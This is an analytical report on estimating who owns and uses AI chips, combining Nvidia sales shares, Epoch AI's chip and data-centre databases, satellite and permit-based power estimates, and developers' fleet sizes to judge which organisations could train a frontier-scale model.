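A hyperscaler pays P × (1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips a hyperscaler gets for each chip that its spending would buy at the average price:

factor = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h = 50 per cent and d = 10 per cent, the factor is (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056. With a 5 per cent discount it is about 1.026. Strictly, h should be the hyperscalers' share of chips, but Nvidia's statements are about revenue. Customers who provide half the revenue at a 10 per cent discount receive 52.6 per cent of the chips, which lowers the factor to 1.053, a negligible change.

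Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, and 21 per cent of 2.7 million H100s and H200s is about 570,000. Multiplying by the correction of 1.056 gives about 600,000. Omdia's figure of 485,000 is lower mainly because Omdia had a lower estimate of Nvidia's total sales that year, which may have covered only part of the year. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Nvidia designed for China at this step, since US hyperscalers have no reason to buy weaker versions.

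Allowing for the discount adds 3 to 6 per cent to a hyperscaler's estimated chip count, which is less than the effect of uncertainty about its share of revenue. For example, raising Meta's share from 11 to 13 per cent adds 18 per cent to its count.

### The hyperscalers' combined share

The remaining chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI attributes every TPU made up to the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outside customers. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. It divides AMD's chips among owners using Omdia's estimate that Meta and Microsoft took about 80 per cent of AMD's main AI chip in 2024. Epoch AI considers that share unusually high and treats it as an upper estimate. It estimates the holdings of xAI and the neocloud CoreWeave from evidence about their data centres instead of sales.

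On these estimates, Google was the largest owner at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total. Its TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total, excluding smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's figures for the five hyperscalers' combined share have varied. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), published on 10 April, reported more than 60 per cent. Epoch AI's newsletter announcing the owners database gave about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Both figures probably come from the same early edition of the database, whose data ran to the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 71 per cent for the fourth quarter of 2025, up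 from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The database's launch post, dated 6 April, now gives "over 70%", so Epoch AI has evidently updated it.

Between the two editions, the figure for early 2024 rose by about three points and the latest one by about four. Since the early 2024 figure also changed, the rise suggests that Epoch AI revised its estimates, not just that the hyperscalers bought more chips in the meantime. The figure to use is 71 per cent, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, measured in H100e.

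Epoch AI also says that the five own around 60 per cent of Nvidia's chips, which is consistent with their owning 71 per cent of the world's compute. Nvidia's chips made up roughly 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so the five's share of them is about 7.8 million. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips add almost 5 million, which brings the total to about 64 per cent of the world's compute. AMD had sold about another 1 million H100e by September 2025, mostly to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and including those chips brings the total to nearly 70 per cent.

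### What the method cannot resolve

Epoch AI cannot fully break down who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. That quarter amounts to more than 3 million H100e, enough for nearly 90 clusters of 37,000 or about 17 of 184,000 if it were neatly divided. Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. Some of it belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote to build up their countries' AI capacity. These projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Companies usually own the hardware, so sovereign AI overlaps with neoclouds.

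Tesla is one identifiable organisation in this remainder. It told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025. That is three times the minimum cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so Tesla belongs on a list of candidate actors, although it could not be identified from Nvidia's sales figures. The remainder may include other companies with similar capacity that have not published a figure.

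This matters more to a regulator than errors in the hyperscalers' totals. Google's 5 million H100e is 27 times the size of the cluster needed to match Grok 4, so Google would stay on the list even if the estimate were twice the true number. For a neocloud, an error of a few tens of thousands of chips could wrongly put it on the list or leave it off.

The shares for 2025 are also uncertain. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the chips in the count were sold after the period the analysts studied. Each percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 sales equals roughly 90,000 H100e, more than two minimum clusters for a 10^26 run. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that Amazon's or Google's share was as low as 5 per cent or as high as 15 per cent, but that still leaves a wide range.

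The timing is uncertain too. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach their final owner and be installed. If the delay is three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. However, the count omits the $21 billion of stock that Nvidia had not yet sold or delivered at that date. The count also includes chips that owners have since retired, but this matters little because everything sold in 2022 and 2023 makes up less than a tenth of the total.

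Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even where outside investors hold part of the title, as they do at one of xAI's data centres. It also warns that two companies' uncertainty ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which of them owns more, because if Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all its customers probably have more.

### Figures for 2026

Epoch AI's analysis of the hyperscalers' share stops at the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final. Its database of chip users, launched in September 2026, also ends in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1). If that continued, companies would buy more than 30 million H100e in 2026, and by the end of the year most existing chips would be missing from today's count.

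Two developments could also change who owns the chips. Nvidia's sales in the quarter ending in January 2026 grew fastest outside the hyperscalers, the part of the market that is hardest to break down by owner. And Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts into about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 per cent of the year's expected TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, they come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. Counting every TPU as Google's will become inaccurate as these chips are delivered.

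*State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and separates those deployed, those being installed and those only announced. That separation is useful because a company can announce a cluster long before it can train anything on it. The index counts chips rather than H100e, so its totals can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

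## Finding and measuring large clusters

Sales figures don't show where the chips are or whether they are running, and they leave about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power without a clear owner. Analysts can instead look for the sites that hold large clusters, estimate how many chips are at each one, and find out who owns them. This can reveal a company too small for Nvidia to mention to investors, if its site has left a trace in public records or is visible from the air.

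### Clusters found through public announcements

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 501 AI supercomputers dating from 2019 to early 2025. An AI supercomputer here is roughly the same as a cluster: a system whose AI chips are on one campus and could support the training of a large model. To be included, a system also needed at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 Nvidia chips. That put the cutoff at about 2,000 H100e, far below the 37,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

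The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, which returned more than 20,000 websites. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems, then checked these by hand. They also used company announcements, a database of notable AI models, and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 often lists the number of processor cores instead of chips, so they divided by the number of cores per chip.

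The full dataset, which includes older systems, has 825 entries, but only 470 were fit for analysis. The researchers dropped 99 that fell outside their definition (mostly because they were too small), 92 that they judged more than 25 per cent likely to be duplicates, 36 that were not clearly a single cluster, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were not yet running. Possible duplicates and clusters not yet running made up about a quarter of the full dataset, so adding up press announcements would have led to a large overcount.

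Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was 43 per cent for Meta, 20 per cent for Microsoft, 10 per cent for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. They found less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for China. The dataset has a matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs. A company's absence from the dataset is therefore weak evidence that it has no large cluster.

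The finding on ownership is more reliable. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. Companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems, so the true shift may be larger. By 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at a US national laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus.

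The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one in 16-bit speed. In H100e, which are based on 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, the figures were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. These shares are based on where the machines are, and a company in another country may be renting them.

The figures for China are the least reliable. Chinese owners stopped reporting to the Top500 in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. China's share in the dataset rose to about 40 per cent at the start of that year and then fell, and the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real. They withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since been redacted or replaced with malware.

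### Finding and dating a site from above

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database that covers fewer sites in much more detail, using satellite images, permits and company statements. By the end of November 2026 the database covered 99 sites. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's running AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the world total comes from Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales.

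The search often starts with a news report that gives only a rough location. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. It then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. From above, data centres look like warehouses, except that they have rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

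Permits help to show what is planned. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the generators' number and power. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres they increasingly install much less, so an estimate of a site's size based on the permit alone can be too low.

Epoch AI works out when a site was built by comparing satellite images taken months apart. Its log *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers an eight-building campus in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Land clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024. Epoch AI dates the full operation of Building 1 to 26 September 2025, four days before the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. The satellite image showed cars parked neatly beside Building 1,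 while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2.

At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the air on 24 March 2026, but there were fewer cars outside. On 22 April Oracle said 200 MW was operational at the site, which is about what two buildings use, so Epoch AI dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. A building can therefore look finished for two months before its chips are running. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated they would be running by 1 November, because in March Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had looked seven months before its expected opening. About 255,000 of the 1,019,000 H100e now listed for Abilene depend on that comparison.

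### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much computing hardware is inside. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts the capacity of each unit from features that show up in satellite images, such as the number and diameter of the fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

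IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment needs, for networking and storage as well as AI chips. Facility power adds electrical losses and cooling, including cooling for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

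One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions. But matches this close are unusual. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. At that margin, a site listed at 184,000 H100e, enough to match Grok 4, could have from 131,000 to 258,000.

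The model fails when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that outsiders would struggle to repeat the work because Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately.

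### From megawatts to chips

To turn power into a number of chips, analysts need the IT power per chip. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, provides unusually good evidence because it disclosed both its GPU count and its power when it prepared to go public. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. During 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 W per GPU. Epoch AI believes virtually all of the added GPUs were H100s and H200s, because Blackwell chips were barely on sale in 2024.

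An H100 draws 700 W. The rest of the power used per chip goes to processors, memory, networking and other equipment. A complete server draws 1,275 W per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for equipment outside the server, which gives 1,454 W. This is within about 1 per cent of the other method's estimate of 1,472 W. At 1,472 W per chip, 1 MW of IT power supports about 680 H100s.

Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 needs about 2,080 W of IT power. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 1 MW of IT power supports roughly 1,200 H100e. To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, analysts therefore have to know or guess which chips it uses. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it looks at what the chip owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

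Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power can easily go wrong when the ratio comes from another site. In its work on chip owners, Epoch AI put Abilene at 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per MW. At that ratio, Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, would have had about 820,000 H100e in September 2026, when its IT power was about 946 MW. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1.11 million H100e in August, at the same power.

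The Abilene ratio was probably wrong because it used facility power instead of IT power. Epoch AI's methodology puts the facility power of each building at 147 MW, so the four buildings total 588 MW, almost exactly the old figure. Its newer log lists the same four buildings at 412 MW of IT power, which gives a ratio of about 1,240 H100e per MW. At that ratio, Colossus 2 would have about 1.17 million H100e, within about 5 per cent of Epoch AI's own estimate.

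The estimate for Colossus 2 rests on better evidence than cooling units. A share-offering document from SpaceX, which merged with xAI, describes a cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, and adding 14 per cent gives 239 MW of IT power. A GB200 is strictly a module containing two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that companies who write "GB200" usually mean single chips, so taking the name literally would double the count.

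The table applies the ratios from other sites to the same 946 MW. The figures come from the Abilene log, the CoreWeave disclosures, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *AI data centers updates*, which records changes to the database.

| Site or fleet | Chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | H100e in 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 | 450,000 |
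| CoreWeave, added in 2024 | H100, H200 | 197,000 | 290 MW | 679 | 640,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 | 750,000 |
| Google Omaha | Several TPU generations | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 | 790,000 |
| Abilene | B200, B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,237 | 1.17 million |
| Lake Mariner | TPUv7 | 293,000 | 210 MW | 1,395 | 1.32 million |

The same power could therefore support from 450,000 to 1.32 million H100e. Revisions to the database can also be large. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it now assumed a mix of other models in place of most of the Ascend 910C chips. The power changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

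A regulator can also use these ratios to work out how large a site to look for. A cluster of 37,000 H100e needs about 54 MW of IT power if it uses H100s and 30 MW if it uses Blackwell chips. A cluster of 184,000 H100e needs about 270 MW with H100s and 150 MW with Blackwell chips. Epoch AI generally covers US sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, and it says smaller ones are harder to find. Its database is therefore well suited to finding sites that could match Grok 4, but it may miss some that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

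### Checking sites against sales and revenue

CoreWeave is the best case for comparing the two approaches, because it publishes its power capacity with its quarterly results. It added 490 MW in 2025. Epoch AI divided that power among chip models in line with Nvidia's overall sales at the time, and estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 GPUs. That brought its running fleet to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

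Epoch AI checked that estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell chips for $3, that customers rent 80 per cent of the capacity, and that new chips come into service steadily through each quarter. Under these assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This gives the estimate some support, but a larger fleet with more idle chips would also fit the reported revenue. If customers rented only 70 per cent of the capacity, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.3 billion.

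Epoch AI also multiplied CoreWeave's 850 MW by the Abilene ratio of 864 H100e per MW and got 734,000, close to its estimate of 781,000. The agreement was probably luck, because the old ratio understated the computing power per MW of a Blackwell site by about as much as CoreWeave's older chips lowered its average. The newer Abilene figures would give about 1.05 million, which is too high because much of CoreWeave's fleet consists of H100s.

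Comparing the estimated number of chips at a site with its owner's purchases can catch only gross errors, where the site estimate exceeds what the owner could have bought. From Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. It originally estimated that about 250,000 of them were at Abilene by September, and concluded that both figures were plausible. The newer log has only 127,000 there at that date, which is also plausible because Oracle has other sites and customers.

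Epoch AI estimated that xAI had roughly 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 by adding about 276,000 at Colossus 1 and 278,000 at Colossus 2. This method tends to undercount because it misses chips in storage or awaiting power until a building starts running.

### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these as the five largest AI data centres by IT power. The last column shows each site's computing power divided by the 184,000 H100e needed to match Grok 4.

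| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | Multiple of the Grok 4 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 8.0 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 4.4 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 5.5 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 4.2 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 4.2 |

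Abilene overtakes New Carlisle if sites are ranked by H100e, because Amazon's Trainium chips have a lower peak speed per watt than Blackwell chips. The order also changes quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old ranking is of little use.

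Sites outside the United States are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, using the early November figure for Colossus 2. With its 81,000 H100e, Horinger could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s.

The multiples in the table are upper limits on what one training run could use. Epoch AI generally treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share a chip owner or operator, even if no network links them. Several users may also share a site. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems of 2019 to 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so developers were not devoting whole sites to a single run.

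### Signs of a bad entry

The most common mistake is to count announced capacity as if it were running. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021, not all of them for AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists a site in Shackelford County, Texas, with a planned 2 GW and 4.2 million H100e but no current capacity. OpenAI also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan. Each entry in a list of clusters needs the date when its chips began running and evidence for that date, such as a company statement that the capacity is in use, because a finished roof doesn't show that the chips are running.

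Confusing facility power with IT power is harder to spot, because both are in megawatts and companies often don't say which they mean. Across Epoch AI's 99 sites, facility power is 20.4 GW and IT power is 15.7 GW, so treating facility power as IT power would inflate the estimated number of chips by 30 per cent. One Epoch AI summary gives New Carlisle about 1.1 GW for roughly 700,000 H100e, while the record of changes gives 910 MW for 686,000. The ratio of the two power figures is almost exactly 1.2, which is the ratio of facility to IT power that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. A site's power supply can be larger than its facility power. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, puts the power supply at Colossus 1 at about 500 MW, while Epoch AI puts its IT power at 340 MW. If a site uses only Blackwell chips and has about 860 H100e per megawatt instead of 1,200, the power figure probably includes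 cooling.

A campus can also appear twice, because companies build in phases and announce each one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 276,000 in July 2025. These are running totals for one site, so adding them together to get 576,000 would overcount its chips. The latest total isn't always the largest. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 209,000 for part of autumn 2025, while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment. Neighbouring sites can also be mistaken for one. Microsoft is working with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next to Oracle's in Abilene, and an analyst who identified sites only by town or developer could easily merge the two. Recording the address, building and chip owner for every entry avoids both errors.

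## Working out which organisations could train a frontier system

Sales figures and satellite images can show who owns AI chips and where the chips are, but listing the organisations that could train a frontier system also requires knowing whose work runs on them.

### Why a list of owners fails

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was about $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the same filing that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in those six months, while by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

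Anthropic will rent the computing power even at what it calls its own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partner companies secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Anthropic leases the computing power from them for five years, for a total of $125.2 billion.

The user of a cluster can also change without a sale. In May 2026 SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100e (280,000 in its later work), which is one and a half times the minimum cluster for matching Grok 4. Anthropic needed the chips because it had planned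 for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

According to SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore recover enough chips to match Grok 4 in the time that the worked example allows for one training run. A regulator should count Colossus 1 only in Anthropic's fleet and record that SpaceX could take it back.

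Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses, but the price of a similar deal allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. It presumes these are Blackwell chips, or about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e, which is all of Colossus 1 and some 100,000 at Colossus 2. By October Anthropic's deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini reports, from about $45 billion for the original three years. Anthropic has therefore probably contracted for much more of Colossus 2 since May.

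Even Google, the largest chip owner in the world, rents chips. A developer can also rent from several suppliers at once, so no single supplier can see all the chips it uses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments as $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, besides the SpaceX deals.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips

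Epoch AI's database of chip users covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It counts the chips each developer has available for research, training and inference, including idle ones. Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range, draws values from those ranges many times, and reports the median result with an interval that contains 90 per cent of the results.

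OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in gigawatts, with 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips it adds each year should resemble what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Epoch AI divides the added power among Nvidia's models on that basis, then divides by the IT power each chip needs, which gives 1.74 million H100e, or about 900 per megawatt. That is between the figures for CoreWeave's H100 and H200 sites (679) and the Blackwell chips at Abilene (1,237), as expected for a mixed fleet.

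The calculation treats 1.9 GW as IT power but allows a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case its fleet would be just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.74 million. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 supports the higher figure. At $2 per H100e per hour, that bill would cover an average of about 930,000 H100e over the year. A fleet growing at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million would have a similar average, about 900,000.

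Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Because a rival's estimate could be biased, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs used the rest, at 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e.

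Evidence from Anthropic's sites fits that total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at two Amazon campuses, as well as the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Its spending fits less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, although by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic's own figure for the year was $7.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the press estimate was roughly right and the gap remains. Cheaper chips, or a fleet that grew mostly late in the year, could explain it.

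For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69 per cent were running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Some of that half is DeepMind's, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud division. Some of the other half is not, because Google also runs advertising and search systems on it. The calculation is:

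DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + non-cloud share × DeepMind's part of the rest

= 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.58 million. The figures 0.35 and 0.57 are largely guesses. Epoch AI argues that Gemini's business customers need less computing power than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which limits the 0.35. For the 0.57, it cites the $16.8 billion that Google's parent company spent in 2025 on a budget line made up mostly of shared AI research, which is close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development.

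Meta's figure also depends on a guess about how the company divides its chips internally. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks 74 per cent were running. Many of them run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Some analysts suggested in mid-2025 that recommender systems took 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs, and the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about half of that year's additions to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes 52 per cent for the lab and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. It calls the range "pretty rough".

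SpaceXAI's chips are easier to count because most of them were at the two Colossus sites. Epoch AI adds 61,000 H100e for other sites and cloud rentals to the 554,000 at Colossus, which gives 615,000. In the documentation, it also allows for a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second phase was already running, which raises the estimate to 635,000.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of the 2025 fleet that a 184,000 cluster takes |
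|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 12% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 18% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 30% |

The database is inconsistent about chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models. Anthropic's total includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude to their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. These make up roughly 10 per cent of its total. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and counting them might raise it by up to 25 per cent. For a list of candidate actors, it is better to leave such chips out, since the developer may be unable to move them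 to training.

### Figures for 2026

The database stops at December 2025, but company statements since then give a rough idea of growth. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, which would take it past 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 to $3 an hour each, that would rent 1.5 to 2.3 million H100e for the quarter.

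SpaceXAI's position is harder to establish because SpaceX keeps adding computing capacity and renting some of it out. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lab had about 1.1 million H100e left after the Colossus 1 rental. By the end of November, Colossus 2 alone had grown to 1,475,000 H100e. Google rents about 280,000 of that. The start-up Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which would rent about 46,000 at Google's price. That leaves at most 1.15 million to cover SpaceXAI and whatever Anthropic uses at Colossus 2.

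### Applying the minimum cluster

Matching Grok 4's training run in 90 days takes 184,000 H100e, and all five developers have enough chips if they can use their whole fleets. If a developer can give only a quarter of its fleet to one run, it needs four times as many, or about 735,000 H100e. Four of the five pass this stricter test, but SpaceXAI, which trained Grok 4, fails with 615,000.

The failure comes from the assumption that one run can use no more than a quarter of a fleet. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would have taken nearly seven months of continuous work on a quarter of the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 in early 2025, but about seven weeks on all of them. xAI must have used much more than a quarter of its chips, trained for much longer than 90 days, or both. Meta used much less than a quarter. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training by late 2024,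 but Epoch AI notes that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000. That is about 13 per cent of its estimated fleet at the end of 2024.

A developer decides what share of its fleet goes to one run, and can change that share quickly. Anthropic told investors that it runs its chips as a single pool shared by all its work. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use at least 66 per cent. A company like that could put far more than a quarter of its chips into one run by postponing experiments.

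The table below varies the assumptions and applies them to the median fleets at the end of 2025.

| Training run (FLOP) | Days | Utilisation | Largest share of fleet for one run | Fleet needed (H100e) | Developers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 90 | 35% | 25% | 147,000 | All five |
| 5 × 10^26 | 90 | 35% | 100% | 184,000 | All five |
| 5 × 10^26 | 90 | 35% | 50% | 367,000 | All five |
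| 5 × 10^26 | 90 | 35% | 25% | 735,000 | All except SpaceXAI |
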